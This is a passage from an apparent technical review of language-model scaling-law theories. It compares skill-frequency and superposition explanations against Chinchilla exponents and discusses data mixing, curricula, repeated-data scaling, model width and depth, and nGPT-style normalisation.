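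They also question an assumption shared by the skills and superposition explanations, that small networks do worse because they lack capacity. A small network may be able to represent a much better solution than training finds. If so, a good enough search for training methods at each network size might entirely remove the power law between loss and parameter count.

### The Chinchilla exponents as a test

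The Chinchilla models allow the same check at a larger scale. The original fit gave a parameter exponent of 0.34, from which the skills theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, reasonably close to the fitted 0.28. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.35 ± 0.02 for parameters and 0.37 ± 0.02 for data. With the new parameter exponent, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26, which is below the refitted value by about five times the combined uncertainty.

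| Theory | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, with a = 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Manifold or kernel, matched to the parameter exponent | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Percolation | 1, or 0.39 if capacity grows with width | 0.5 |
| Token statistics | no prediction | 0.14 to 0.19 on two small datasets |
| Superposition, layer averaging and softmax | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chinchilla refit | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |

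The simplest version of the skills theory fails this test, while the theories that predict equal exponents pass. The skills theory could still fit the result with different learning dynamics. The Chinchilla models saw each token about once, so their data exponent is also a step exponent, which depends on how long rare skills take to learn. A value of 0.37 would follow if learning time grew as p(k)^(-0.70), so that a skill 100 times rarer took 25 times as long to learn instead of 100 times. This is plausible, since the sparse-parity networks trained with Adam had an exponent of −0.81. The Domino model, which makes the two exponents equal, gives 0.35. But Zou and colleagues' argument that common patterns get a head start would lower the prediction to 0.13 or less. We therefore can't infer much about the skill frequencies from this test unless we know the learning dynamics.

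There may also be no single data exponent to explain. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size and found exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, and their fits had a much smaller error than the usual formula. The skills theory can accommodate this. In Michaud's smoother formula, the part of the loss that more data can remove from a model of fixed size falls with an exponent of (a − 1)/a when data is scarce and 1/a when it is plentiful. For a = 1.35, these are 0.26 and 0.74. The formula predicts larger data exponents for smaller models because they run out of capacity sooner. Researchers could check this prediction with the existing data.

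### Data early, softmax late

Liu and Gore suggest that both kinds of theory may be right, at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat, so the softmax behaves almost linearly and the exponents depend on the data, as in kernel theories. Later, the predictions become sharply peaked and the one-third law applies. The exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 from token statistics would describe the early stage, and the Chinchilla exponents would describe the late stage.

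This compromise predicts a visible change of slope. The loss on a given text, minus its floor, should fall slowly at first and more steeply once the predictions are peaked. The results on TinyStories don't fit this well. Its simple stories are presumably more predictable than Wikipedia, so the one-third law should take over early, but the exponent was only 0.185.

The difference could also come from the measurements. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the entropy as a power law of context length without subtracting a floor. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Pythia losses, leaving out the floor nearly halved the parameter exponent. A correction of that size would bring the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 close to 1/3. The two theories also describe different limits. Cagnetta and colleagues trained each model until the amount of data limited it, while Liu and Gore argue that the number of steps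 limits large training runs, and that a model could keep improving by reusing data if the data is good and varied enough.

### Experiments that would discriminate

In the January 2026 essay, Michaud admits that no clean experiment could now falsify the quanta hypothesis. Its supporters can explain gradual learning by saying that some tokens require several skills, and they can attribute a scaling exponent that differs from the predicted one to the optimiser. Specific versions of the hypothesis and its rivals still make predictions that could fail.

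The most direct experiment would change the skew of the data while keeping the architecture and training method fixed. If the frequency exponent a rises from 1.2 to 1.5 in an artificial language, the skills theory predicts that the parameter exponent rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so halving the reducible loss would take 4 times the parameters instead of 32 times. If the parameter exponent depends on the network rather than the data, halving the loss would take about 8 times the parameters in both cases, and only the coefficient would change. The experiment should keep a at or below 1.5, because above that the exponent depends on the data even in the superposition toy model.

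Barkeshli and colleagues made some steps of the random walk much more likely than others, though the probabilities still did not follow a power law. The data exponent stayed at about 0.74, and the parameter exponent fell from 1.03 to 0.93, a change within the spread of the fits. They have not yet varied the skew continuously into the power-law range.

Training models of many sizes on TinyStories would test the theories against each other on real text. If the data exponent of 0.185 is accurate, the skills theory predicts a parameter exponent of 0.23, kernel theories predict 0.185, and Liu and Gore's theory predicts about 1/3 at the best model shape. All the fits would have to treat the loss floor the same way.

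Another experiment would fix the number of different tokens, D, and train for longer by repeating them. The loss should stay on the one-third curve for several passes through the data if the number of steps is the limit, but level off at a value that depends on D if the number of different tokens is the limit. Replacing the softmax and cross-entropy in a transformer, with the data unchanged, would test the one-third law. This change made the exponent depend on the data in a single-layer network, but nobody has shown the same for a language model.

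## Choosing and ordering training data by skill

In the skills model, a network learns rare skills late because few training examples use them. The model therefore suggests that developers could get more out of training by choosing data that uses rare skills more often than ordinary text does.

### Flattening the frequencies

Suppose there are 1,000 skills with a frequency exponent a of 1.4, each example uses one skill, and a network needs 100 examples of a skill to learn it. The rarest skill appears in about one natural example in 47,000, so the network needs 4.7 million examples to learn it. If all skills are equally frequent, 100,000 examples are enough, 47 times fewer.

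Developers of multilingual models often choose something between these extremes to give rare languages more weight. They use temperature sampling, which raises each natural frequency to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Applied to a power law, this divides the exponent a by T. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, list the values of T in eight such models, and the most common are 1.43 and 3.33. In the example with 1,000 skills, they would have these effects:

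| Sampling | Exponent after sampling | Examples needed to learn the commonest skill | Examples needed to learn the rarest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.4 | 300 | 4,700,000 |
| T = 1.43 | 0.98 | 800 | 690,000 |
| T = 3.33 | 0.42 | 9,300 | 170,000 |
| Equal | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Flattening delays learning of the common skills, which matter most for the average loss. After 50,000 natural examples, the network has learned the 39 most common skills, which cover 86% of ordinary text. After 50,000 equally weighted examples, it has seen each skill only 50 times and learned none. Equal weighting does better only at 100,000 examples, when the network learns all the skills at once. One of the listed models, mmBERT, raises T in stages from 1.43 to 3.33, so common languages dominate early in training and rare ones get a larger share later.

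Language presumably requires far more skills than any training budget can cover, so weighting them all equally would leave too few examples to learn each one. In this simple model, the best use of D examples is to give 100 each to the D/100 most common skills and none to the rest. The number of skills learned would then grow in proportion to D instead of D^(1/a). At a = 1.4, the data exponent would rise from 0.29 to 0.40.

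This plan requires a list of skills and a way to tell which skill each example uses. Nobody has either for natural language. Gradient clusters and sparse-autoencoder features give different lists.

Flattening also requires enough distinct examples. To find 100 natural examples of the rarest skill, someone has to collect and sort through 4.7 million examples. Flattening therefore reduces the number of training steps but not the amount of text to gather, unless people or other models write new examples. Developers can also repeat the few examples they have, but the network may then memorise them instead of learning the skill. UniMax, one of the methods that Chen, Miao and colleagues describe, weights sources equally but caps the number of times each is repeated, and this cap needs careful tuning.

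Training time may also fall by less than a factor of 47. In the sparse-parity networks trained with Adam, learning time grew only as p(k)^(-0.81), which would reduce the factor to about 22. In the Domino model, where a skill's learning time doesn't depend on its frequency, flattening would save no time.

Finally, the network may be too small. If it has room for n skills, it should learn those more common than p(n). Since n is proportional to N, this threshold falls as N^(-a). *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports a threshold frequency that follows a power law in model size, and abrupt transitions in what models learn as the data mixture changes. Showing a small model a rare fact more often may therefore have no effect until the fact's frequency crosses the threshold.

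### Why frequency alone gives the wrong order

The calculations above treat skills as independent. If some skills build on others, the best mixture also depends on what the network has already learned. Minniti and colleagues give the example of a network that has to compute x^8. Even if every training example requires x^8, learning it directly may be much harder than first learning to square a number and then doing so three times in a row.

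The rule that learning time is proportional to difficulty divided by frequency comes from a simple argument about gradient descent. Each update moves the parameters towards a missing skill by an amount proportional to the skill's frequency (the share of examples that need it) times the slope of the loss on those examples. The difficulty is the distance the parameters must move divided by that slope. Learning a prerequisite can shorten the distance, steepen the slope, or do both.

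Suppose that a combined skill appears in 1% of examples and has a difficulty of 100, while one of its parts appears alone in 0.2% and has a difficulty of 5. Once the network knows the part, the difficulty of the combined skill drops to 10. In arbitrary units of time, the possible routes compare as follows:

| Route | Time for the part | Time for the combined skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined skill directly | – | 100 / 0.01 = 10,000 | 10,000 |
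| Part first | 5 / 0.002 = 2,500 | 10 / 0.01 = 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Part first, shown in 1% of examples | 5 / 0.01 = 500 | 10 / 0.01 = 1,000 | 1,500 |

A curriculum sorted by frequency would start with the combined skill, which is the slowest order. In this case, it is best to add examples of the component skill, even though that skill is rarely useful by itself.

Training on a fixed random mixture isn't necessarily the slowest option, however, because the mixture contains examples of both skills from the start, and the network makes faster progress on whichever is easier to learn. Minniti and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum. Deliberately ordering the data should help most when the natural mixture contains too few examples of the prerequisite skills, and may help little otherwise.

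### Skill-It

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) measured dependencies between skills and used them to set the training mixture. They count a set of texts as a skill if training on some of them lowers the loss on the others. They say skill i helps skill j if learning j from an equal mix of both takes a network no more data than learning it from examples of j alone.

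Testing every pair takes a number of training runs that grows with the square of the number of skills. A cheaper method trains briefly on each skill and records how much the loss on the others falls. The algorithm, Skill-It, then adjusts the mixture in rounds:

new weight of skill i ∝ old weight of skill i · exp(η · sum over j of A(i,j) · loss on skill j)

Here A(i,j) measures how much skill i helps skill j, and η controls the size of the adjustments. A skill gains weight relative to others when it helps with skills on which the model still has a high loss.

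The researchers first checked that such dependencies exist. In LEGO, an artificial logic task, each example is a chain of statements such as "b = not y", and the i-th skill is to work out the i-th variable in the chain. A model with 125 million parameters learned the third skill in 36% fewer steps from an equal mix of the first three than from examples of the third alone. They found a similar effect in Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks. Mixing in three related tasks gave a 4.1% lower loss on Spanish question generation than training on that task alone, even though the mix had only a quarter as many examples of it.

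Some measured dependencies were not logical prerequisites. In three-digit addition, the model learned the ones digit faster when it also practised the tens digit, although computing the ones digit doesn't require the tens.

Chen, Roberts and colleagues compared Skill-It with random sampling, with curricula that started with the easiest or the hardest examples, and with equal weighting of the skills. On LEGO, Skill-It reached 99.4% accuracy, about 36 percentage points above random sampling. Equal weighting also greatly reduced the loss on every skill, but more slowly than Skill-It. On 23 categories of Natural Instructions, the gain was much smaller, and Skill-It's loss was 3.2% lower than random sampling's.

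The largest test used a model with 3 billion parameters that had already trained on a trillion tokens. With the Skill-It mixture, it scored higher on a set of benchmarks after 1 billion further tokens than it did after 3 billion from an equal mix of sources. However, the "skills" were seven data sources, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and the mixture stayed fixed throughout. The result therefore supports choosing sources by how much they help with the target tasks, but it isn't evidence about whether learning skills in a particular order helps.

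The paper that introduced the method reports difficulty in finding suitable skills. When Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, was divided by type of instruction, nearly every group helped every other, and weighting the groups equally lowered the loss by only 0.007. When a collection of legal texts was divided by source, hardly any group helped another. The paper also tests whether the LEGO skills can be recovered without labels. Clustering examples by how their loss changed during training identified the right skill 61% of the time, while clustering them by their vector representations did so at most 39% of the time.

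### Later tests of mixtures and curricula

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested Skill-It and other mixing methods on six combinations of data sources, using models with 160 million parameters. Skill-It beat equal weighting on five of them, by 0.18 to 0.73 points of perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss in nats). On the sixth, a mixture of code and web text, it was worse by 0.55 points. On the full set of seven sources, perplexity was 26.24 with Skill-It and 26.43 with equal weighting, a difference in loss of about 0.007 nats.

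Even these small gains required an extra training run for each source to measure the dependencies. When the researchers limited the extra training to half the length of one run, Skill-It beat equal weighting on only three of the six combinations. None of the earlier methods they tested beat equal weighting on all six.

Chen, Hu and colleagues traced the problem to inaccurate estimates of how much each source helps the others. Skill-It measures these effects once, before the main run, and then only rescales them by the current loss. Their method, Aioli, keeps measuring them during training. Without extra runs, it beat equal weighting on all six combinations, by an average of 0.27 points. Skill-It's average gain was 0.24 points, so Aioli was hardly better on average, but it was more reliable and used less compute.

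Gains can be larger when the baseline is training without a chosen mixture. *Olmix* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, changes a set of training domains over five rounds, as happens in real model development. Optimised mixtures improved performance on downstream tasks by 11.6% compared with training without mixing. Reusing earlier mixtures worked as well as recomputing them after each change and took 74% less compute. But these are mixtures of domains, so the result doesn't show that dividing the data by skill would work better. Chen, Miao and colleagues add that learned mixtures often transfer poorly to other data, models or goals, and that equal weighting and weighting by size remain strong baselines.

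Curriculum studies usually order texts by surface difficulty. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) uses measures such as lexical diversity, length and how well a text compresses. For three curricula that had worked well early in training, the researchers took the data the model had seen up to its best point, shuffled it and trained again. This worked better than training on a random sample of the whole dataset, and keeping the curriculum's order worked better still, so selection and order both contributed. However, the researchers chose these three curricula because they had peaked early, and in each the model's performance later dropped.

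*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) comes closest to a null result. It compares random order with three linguistic curricula on Pythia models, using a statistical model to divide training into phases. The sequence of phases was the same under all four orders, but the curricula changed how long each phase lasted and which texts the language model saw during it. In smaller models, random order led to noisier gradients and less stability late in training, but these differences narrowed as models grew. Sorting by difficulty also partly sorted the texts by source, so the study can't separate the effects of difficulty and source.

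The shared phases fit the idea that a network largely determines its own learning order, provided the data contains what it needs. But a long sentence or a rare word doesn't necessarily require an advanced skill, so a curriculum based on surface difficulty may not put prerequisites first. The studies therefore don't show whether a curriculum based on the dependencies between skills would help a large model.

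### A scaling law for repeated data

Developers who run out of new text can train for longer by repeating what they have. Xu and colleagues derived a scaling law for this case from the skills model. A network can learn a skill only if the data contains enough distinct examples of it, and repeating the same text doesn't add any. The relevant quantity is therefore the number of unique tokens, U, regardless of the number of passes. Their law, SoftQ, takes the theory section's formula with the sharpness constant ρ and replaces D with U.

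To test it, they trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million unique tokens. For each of the 20 combinations, they searched for the best number of passes, learning rate and weight decay. They compared SoftQ with the Chinchilla formula, with Michaud's formula, and with an earlier law by Muennighoff and colleagues in which repeated tokens count for less and less. They also fitted each law to another group's experiments:

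| Law | Fitted constants | Typical error, all 20 models | Typical error predicting the 400-million-token models from the rest | Typical error, other group's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Michaud | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Michaud's formula has the fewest constants, yet its error on the 20 models is about half that of the Chinchilla formula. This is good evidence that model size and data jointly limit one quantity. According to the fitted SoftQ law, doubling the unique data from 100 to 200 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.15 nats for the smallest model and 0.23 for the largest, whereas the Chinchilla formula gives the same reduction for both. For the largest model with 100 million tokens, doubling the parameters instead would lower the loss by only about 0.014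 nats.

The fit is much weaker evidence about skills. SoftQ implies a frequency exponent a of 1.14 on the researchers' own data and 1.59 on the other group's. The fitted loss floor is 0.31 nats in the first case and 2.44 in the second. It drops almost to zero when the fit excludes the models trained on 400 million tokens, which would mean that text is almost perfectly predictable. The law is useful for interpolation and short extrapolation, but its constants can't be read as properties of language.

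The SoftQ law also did not change how Xu and colleagues trained their models, because they chose the training settings by search and fitted the law to the results. They then used it to express the benefit of masked-input regularisation as an equivalent increase in unique data. In this technique, the model trains on each text both as written and with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised details. Masking lowered the average loss at every model size on 100 million tokens, so no scaling law was needed to show that it helped. According to the SoftQ law, masking with 200 to 400 million tokens was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data. At 200 million tokens, estimates of this factor from the other laws ranged from 1.06 to 1.47.

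### Whether training runs out of steps or data

The premise that repeating data adds no new rare skills appears to conflict with Liu and Gore's view that the number of training steps limits pretraining. If they are right, more passes over a large and varied dataset could keep lowering the loss. They hold that more data helps in ordinary training mainly because each new batch comes with another step.

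The experiments by Xu and colleagues support part of this argument. With 100 million unique tokens, a single pass was far from enough:

| Model size | Loss after one pass | Loss with tuned repetition and weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 4.87 | 3.62 | 32 |
| 257 million | 5.03 | 3.42 | 16 |
| 1.4 billion | 5.30 | 3.34 | 16 |

One pass is only about 380 updates at their batch size, so these models had too few training steps. But repeating the data helped only up to a point. With ordinary weight decay, the best number of passes was between 8 and 32 for the three model sizes tested, and training for longer increased the loss on new text. With stronger weight decay, no tuned model used more than 64 passes. Even for an infinitely large model with tuned repetition, SoftQ predicts a loss of 3.30 nats with 100 million unique tokens and 2.83 with 400 million,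 so at this scale the one-third law can't continue indefinitely on repeated text.

This doesn't refute Liu and Gore, who make their claim only for datasets that are already large and varied. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had as little as 0.07 unique tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Liu and Gore's own evidence doesn't settle the matter either, because it comes mainly from runs they treat as a single pass through the data, in which steps and unique tokens increase together.

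In the skills model, the number of training steps limits which skills the network has time to learn, and the unique data limits which skills it could learn with unlimited time. Repeating data therefore helps until the network has learned all the skills that the unique data can teach. This is consistent with earlier experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which a modest amount of repetition was nearly as good as new text, but further repetition helped less and less. It is not yet known how many passes a large model can make over trillions of tokens before repetition stops helping.

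The data limit also depends on the training method. On the same 100 million tokens, stronger weight decay and retuned settings lowered the loss of the 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42, and adding masking lowered it to 3.40. In the skills model, the number of skills the network can learn from the data depends on U/t, where t is the number of distinct examples needed per skill. A technique that helps as much as having 1.3 times the data is equivalent to reducing t from 100 to about 77. The network could then learn skills about 1.3 times rarer, without anyone having to identify those skills or find more examples of them.

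## Choosing width, depth and weight constraints

The skills theory describes a model's size only by its parameter count, while the superposition theory has separate loss terms for width and depth. The superposition theory therefore implies a best shape for a model of a given size, which engineers can use directly.

### The best ratio of width to depth

In Liu and Gore's formula, the best width for N parameters satisfies m³ = c′ · N / (24 · c″), where c′ and c″ are the coefficients for width and depth. Since N = 12 · l · m², the best ratio is the same for models of every size:

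m / l = c′ / (2 · c″)

The coefficients for the Chinchilla models, 381 for width and 2.98 for depth, give a width-to-depth ratio of about 64. Those for Pythia give a ratio of about 37.

At a ratio of 64, a model with a billion parameters has a width of about 1,750 and 27 layers. The table compares it with other shapes of the same size, assuming that each model trains on the best amount of data for its compute:

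| Width divided by depth | Width | Layers | Loss from width and depth (nats) | Increase in reducible loss | Extra compute to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,100 | 69 | 0.389 | 9.5% | about 70% |
| 32 | 1,390 | 43 | 0.344 | 2.5% | about 16% |
| 64 | 1,750 | 27 | 0.327 | – | – |
| 128 | 2,200 | 17 | 0.346 | 2.9% | about 19% |
| 256 | 2,770 | 11 | 0.412 | 13% | about 100% |

Liu and Gore say that ratios from about 20 to 180 raise the reducible loss by less than 5%. Their coefficients give a slightly narrower range, from 24 to 157, and an increase of about 7% at 20 and 180. Either way, the loss changes little near the optimum, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that shape hardly matters over a wide range. But the shape is still worth getting roughly right, because the reducible loss falls only as the one-sixth power of compute, so making up for a 5% increase takes about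 a third more compute.

The Chinchilla, Pythia, GPT-3 and Farseer models already had ratios of width to depth close to the predicted one, which Liu and Gore find unsurprising because the designers probably tried several shapes. So far, the theory mostly explains a choice that designers had already made. The predicted ratio also depends partly on that choice, since the theory's coefficients come from models that cluster around it. Judging by Kaplan and colleagues' 6-layer model, the predicted penalties for very wide, shallow models are probably too high.

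The formula could be more useful for new designs. Liu and Gore expect the coefficients to depend on the activation function, the attention mechanism, the normalisation and the mix of training data. A developer could fit c′ and c″ to a set of small models and calculate the ratio for a large one. The fit wouldn't need to be very precise, because if the true ratio is 64, a model built at 37 has a reducible loss less than 2% higher than one built at 64.

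### A sweep of small models that favours depth

With a constant ratio, a model with eight times the parameters has twice as many layers. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, found that the best depth grows faster than this. They trained transformers of 152 shapes at twelve sizes, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. Within each size they varied depth and width, and adjusted the feed-forward layers to keep the parameter count within 0.5% of the target. They then fitted a curve to the losses, which gave

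best depth ≈ 5.3 · (N / 1 million)^0.46

Eight times the parameters then calls for 2.6 times as many layers. The two rules disagree by a factor of about three at the largest size in the sweep, and by more if one extrapolates:

| Parameters | Layers at a constant ratio of 64 | Layers from the fitted curve | Best depth among the shapes trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| 30 million | 8 | 25 | 32 |
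| 50 million | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| 1 billion | 27 | 126 (extrapolated) | – |

Scale is one possible reason. Every model in the sweep is smaller than even the two small Pythia models that Liu and Gore left out of their fit for width and depth.

The models in the sweep were also unusual. They read text as single bytes, with a vocabulary of 256 and a context of 256 bytes, and each attention head had only four dimensions, where 64 is common. A 50-million-parameter model with 32 layers is about 360 wide, which is enough to give every possible output its own direction without overlap. Being narrow may therefore hurt its performance less than it would for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Byte-level models also have to assemble letters into words, which may take extra layers.

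Sun and colleagues trained all shapes with the same recipe, without matching their compute or tuning the settings for each depth. They cite earlier work in which adapting learning rates and initial weights to depth made deep models more efficient. Such tuning might favour depth even more, so it may not bring the two results closer together.

If the width term fell as 1/m^p and the depth term as 1/l^q, the best depth would grow as N^(p/(p + 2q)). Equal exponents give N^(1/3), while the sweep's N^0.46 requires p to be about 1.7 times q. Taken at face value, the sweep therefore means that the width and depth exponents can't both be 1 in small byte-level models. The fits to the Chinchilla models, however, gave p slightly below q.

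However, the value 0.46 is uncertain. Sun and colleagues tested their curve by leaving out one model size at a time and predicting its losses from the others. The typical error was 0.070, compared with 0.072 for an alternative that modelled depth and width separately, as Liu and Gore do. The alternative was better for choosing shapes. The shapes chosen with it had losses averaging 0.0016 above the lowest, compared with 0.0060 for those chosen with the curve. Sun and colleagues do not offer their curve as a rule for large models.

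Sun and colleagues also looked for a property that good shapes share. In the toy model of superposition, one can read the overlaps directly from the feature directions, but a deep network has no single set of directions. They therefore measured how the whole network responds to its input. They treated each input as a list of numbers and calculated how a slight change in each number would affect the outputs. For every pair of input numbers, they took the inner product of the two effects and averaged it over many texts. Their measure, F, is the square root of the sum of the squares of these averages. It is large when the outputs react strongly to small changes, and especially when changes to many of the input numbers move the outputs in the same direction.

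At each size from 10 million parameters up, shapes with a lower loss also had a lower F, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters there was almost no correlation. Sun and colleagues suggest that a poorly shaped network amplifies errors. When a model fits noise in directions that the training data hardly constrains, it becomes oversensitive in those directions, which raises both F and the error. They prove this for linear regression, but for language models it is an interpretation of a correlation. F also can't help choose a shape in advance, because it can be calculated only after training, when the loss is already known.

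### Keeping vectors at unit length

Liu and colleagues also propose encouraging superposition when training language models, so that smaller models can match larger ones. In their toy model, weight decay weakened superposition, and stronger superposition gave a lower loss at the same width. Developers could therefore use less weight decay or fix the length of vectors at 1. Liu and colleagues cite NVIDIA's nGPT, the "normalized Transformer", as an example. Its design did not come from the superposition explanation of scaling, because nGPT appeared earlier, in October 2024.

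*nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) rescales the vectors that make up the embedding, attention and feed-forward matrices to length 1 after every training step. The hidden vector has length 1 throughout the network, so it lies on a sphere. Each attention or feed-forward block outputs a point on the sphere. The hidden vector moves part of the way towards that point, by a fraction that the network learns separately for each dimension, and is then rescaled to length 1. In trained models these fractions were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4.

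With all lengths equal to 1, a token's score is the cosine of an angle and lies between −1 and 1. This range would make confident predictions impossible. With 50,000 tokens, a token with a score of 1 would get a probability of only 0.015% even if all the others scored −1. The network therefore learns a multiplier for each token's score. The design has no weight decay and no warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually.

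Loshchilov and colleagues trained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. To reach the same loss as an ordinary transformer, nGPT needed 4 times fewer tokens with a context of 1,000 tokens, 10 times fewer with 4,000 and 20 times fewer with 8,000. Each step took 80% longer at a context of 4,000, so training there was about 5.6 times faster rather than 10. They expected better code to reduce the overhead.

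Later comparisons found much smaller gains. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, trained 0.5-billion-parameter models on 5 to 70 billion tokens and tuned each architecture's settings. On average, nGPT learned 1.8 times faster than an ordinary transformer. When they gave the ordinary transformer QK normalisation, a common technique that rescales only the query and key vectors inside attention, the advantage shrank to 1.29 times. Each nGPT step also took about 10% longer, so measured in time, nGPT was only roughly 1.2 times faster.

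Franke and colleagues list several differences that may explain the gap. The original experiments repeated a dataset of about 9 billion tokens up to 50 times, while theirs used each text at most once. The original contexts were also up to four times longer. Numerical precision may also matter, since Loshchilov and colleagues report in the notes to their public code that storing weights in a 16-bit format hurts the ordinary transformer much more than nGPT. They warn that this code exaggerates the speed-ups, but their original experiments stored the weight matrices in the same format.

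Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), two of nGPT's designers, ran the largest test in *Training nGPT*, applying the method to models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. These models combine attention with recurrent layers and are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. At all six sizes, the validation loss was 2.6% to 3.4% lower than that of the unnormalised version, and the largest model needed about half as many tokens to reach the same loss.

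| Comparison | Model size | Ordinary model used as baseline | Reduction in tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loshchilov and colleagues | 0.5 and 1 billion | No QK normalisation | 4 to 20 times |
| Franke and colleagues | 0.5 billion | No QK normalisation | 1.8 times |
| Franke and colleagues | 0.5 billion | QK normalisation | 1.29 times |
| Loshchilov and Ginsburg | 30 billion, 3.2 billion active per token | Different optimiser and learning-rate schedule | about 2 times |

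So nGPT seems to learn faster, but by a factor closer to 1.3 to 2 than to 20. The figure for the largest model overstates the effect of normalisation, because Loshchilov and Ginsburg also changed the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule. Among normalised models, one setting of their optimiser alone reduced the tokens needed by 15% to 20%.

### Whether superposition causes the gain

None of these experiments varied superposition while holding everything else fixed, and there are reasons to doubt that superposition explains the speed-up. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary language models, trained with weight decay, already represent every token in strong superposition. If so, forcing vectors to length 1 can't add many missing features to the model and could at most arrange the existing ones better. Loshchilov and colleagues found smaller inner products between token vectors in nGPT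 than in the ordinary transformer, but they attribute this partly to the unequal lengths of the ordinary vectors, and they didn't test whether smaller overlaps lowered the loss.

Much of the benefit also comes from a part of the network that the superposition theory doesn't describe. In a smaller experiment by Franke and colleagues, QK normalisation alone improved an ordinary transformer by 2.1%, and the full nGPT design improved it by 3.0%. QK normalisation controls how sharply attention heads focus, and it doesn't force features to share dimensions. The gain rose to 3.4% when they required the weight vectors to have a length of at most 1 instead of exactly 1. An exact length of 1 is therefore unnecessary, although the average lengths stayed close to 1 in a related design.

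Franke and colleagues attribute the speed-up to easier optimisation. In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds its output to the hidden vector, so the vector grows longer and later layers have to produce larger outputs to have any influence. Keeping the length fixed prevents this. It also puts the inputs of all layers on a similar scale, so one learning rate suits more of the parameters. Loshchilov and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that some attention matrices in their ordinary models had nearly collapsed into fewer dimensions. This may have limited what those layers could learn.

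Newer optimisers provide further evidence for the optimisation account. They fix the overall size of each weight matrix instead of the length of each vector in it. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) explains the distinction. Fixing only the overall size does little to enforce superposition, because the vector of a rare feature could still shrink to almost nothing while others grew. Even so, the three such optimisers tested in *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (2026) all reached a lower loss than a standard optimiser with weight decay.

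*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports the same for a model with 130 million parameters, at every training length from 1 to 128 billion tokens. It also shows why the gain is unlikely to come from better representations. In a network with normalisation layers, doubling a weight matrix and halving the learned scale in front of it does not change any output. Fixing the size of the matrix therefore changes only the path that training takes, not the functions the network can compute.

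The advice to use less weight decay has even less support. nGPT removes weight decay, but its fixed vector lengths already keep the weights from growing. In ordinary transformers weight decay can be very useful, as Xu and colleagues found in experiments with repeated text. A fair test of the superposition account would change the decay only on the token vectors, keep the effective learning rate the same, and check whether the overlaps and the loss change together.

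### Experts, loops and optimisers

Liu and Gore apply their hypothesis of fixed exponents to several newer designs. They expect mixtures of experts and looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, to mainly change the depth coefficient c″, because both affect how well the layers process information. A better optimiser should lower the coefficient of the training term. They cite Muon, which makes each update to a weight matrix about equally large in all directions. It appears to speed up training by a constant factor without changing the exponent much.

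An optimiser that needs half as many steps to reach a given loss saves half the compute at every scale. If it runs for the original number of steps, it lowers the training term by 21%, since 2^(-1/3) is about 0.79. The saving from a better exponent would keep growing with scale.

The available comparisons mostly suggest that architecture changes the constant factor in a scaling law rather than the exponent. Franke and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their own variant of nGPT and to an ordinary transformer, with 32 million to 1 billion parameters. The two compute exponents were not significantly different (p = 0.073), and the stated uncertainties imply a gap of only about 0.003. Loshchilov and Ginsburg describe the loss of their normalised mixtures of experts with a compute exponent of about 0.054, close to the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues had found for much simpler transformers six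 years earlier. Neither figure allows for a loss floor, and the data differ, so the similarity is only suggestive.

One of Loshchilov and Ginsburg's comparisons fits less well. They trained the normalised models with two activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside the feed-forward blocks. The better one, SwiGLU, lowered the training loss by 0.008 nats in the smallest model and 0.015 in the largest. If SwiGLU changed only a coefficient, its advantage should have shrunk as the loss fell, not grown. But the differences are small, and a change that lowers one coefficient and raises another could also produce a growing gap over a limited range.

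The same models can be used to check the softmax explanation of training time. In an earlier nGPT with 8 billion parameters, the average multiplier on the token scores grew only logarithmically with the number of steps. In the derivation of the one-third law, the scale of the scores grows much faster, as the cube root of training time. A falling learning rate would explain some of the difference.

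The formula implies a testable limit for mixtures of experts, because adding experts increases the number of parameters but not the width. The 30-billion-parameter model in Loshchilov and Ginsburg's experiments is 2,048 wide, while an ordinary model of that size with a width-to-depth ratio of 64 would be about 5,400 wide. With the Chinchilla coefficient, their width terms would be 0.19 and 0.07 nats, respectively. If experts improve only the processing in the layers, adding more of them at a fixed width could not remove this difference, and the loss should level off. If the loss kept falling well past that point, experts would have to reduce the width term too.

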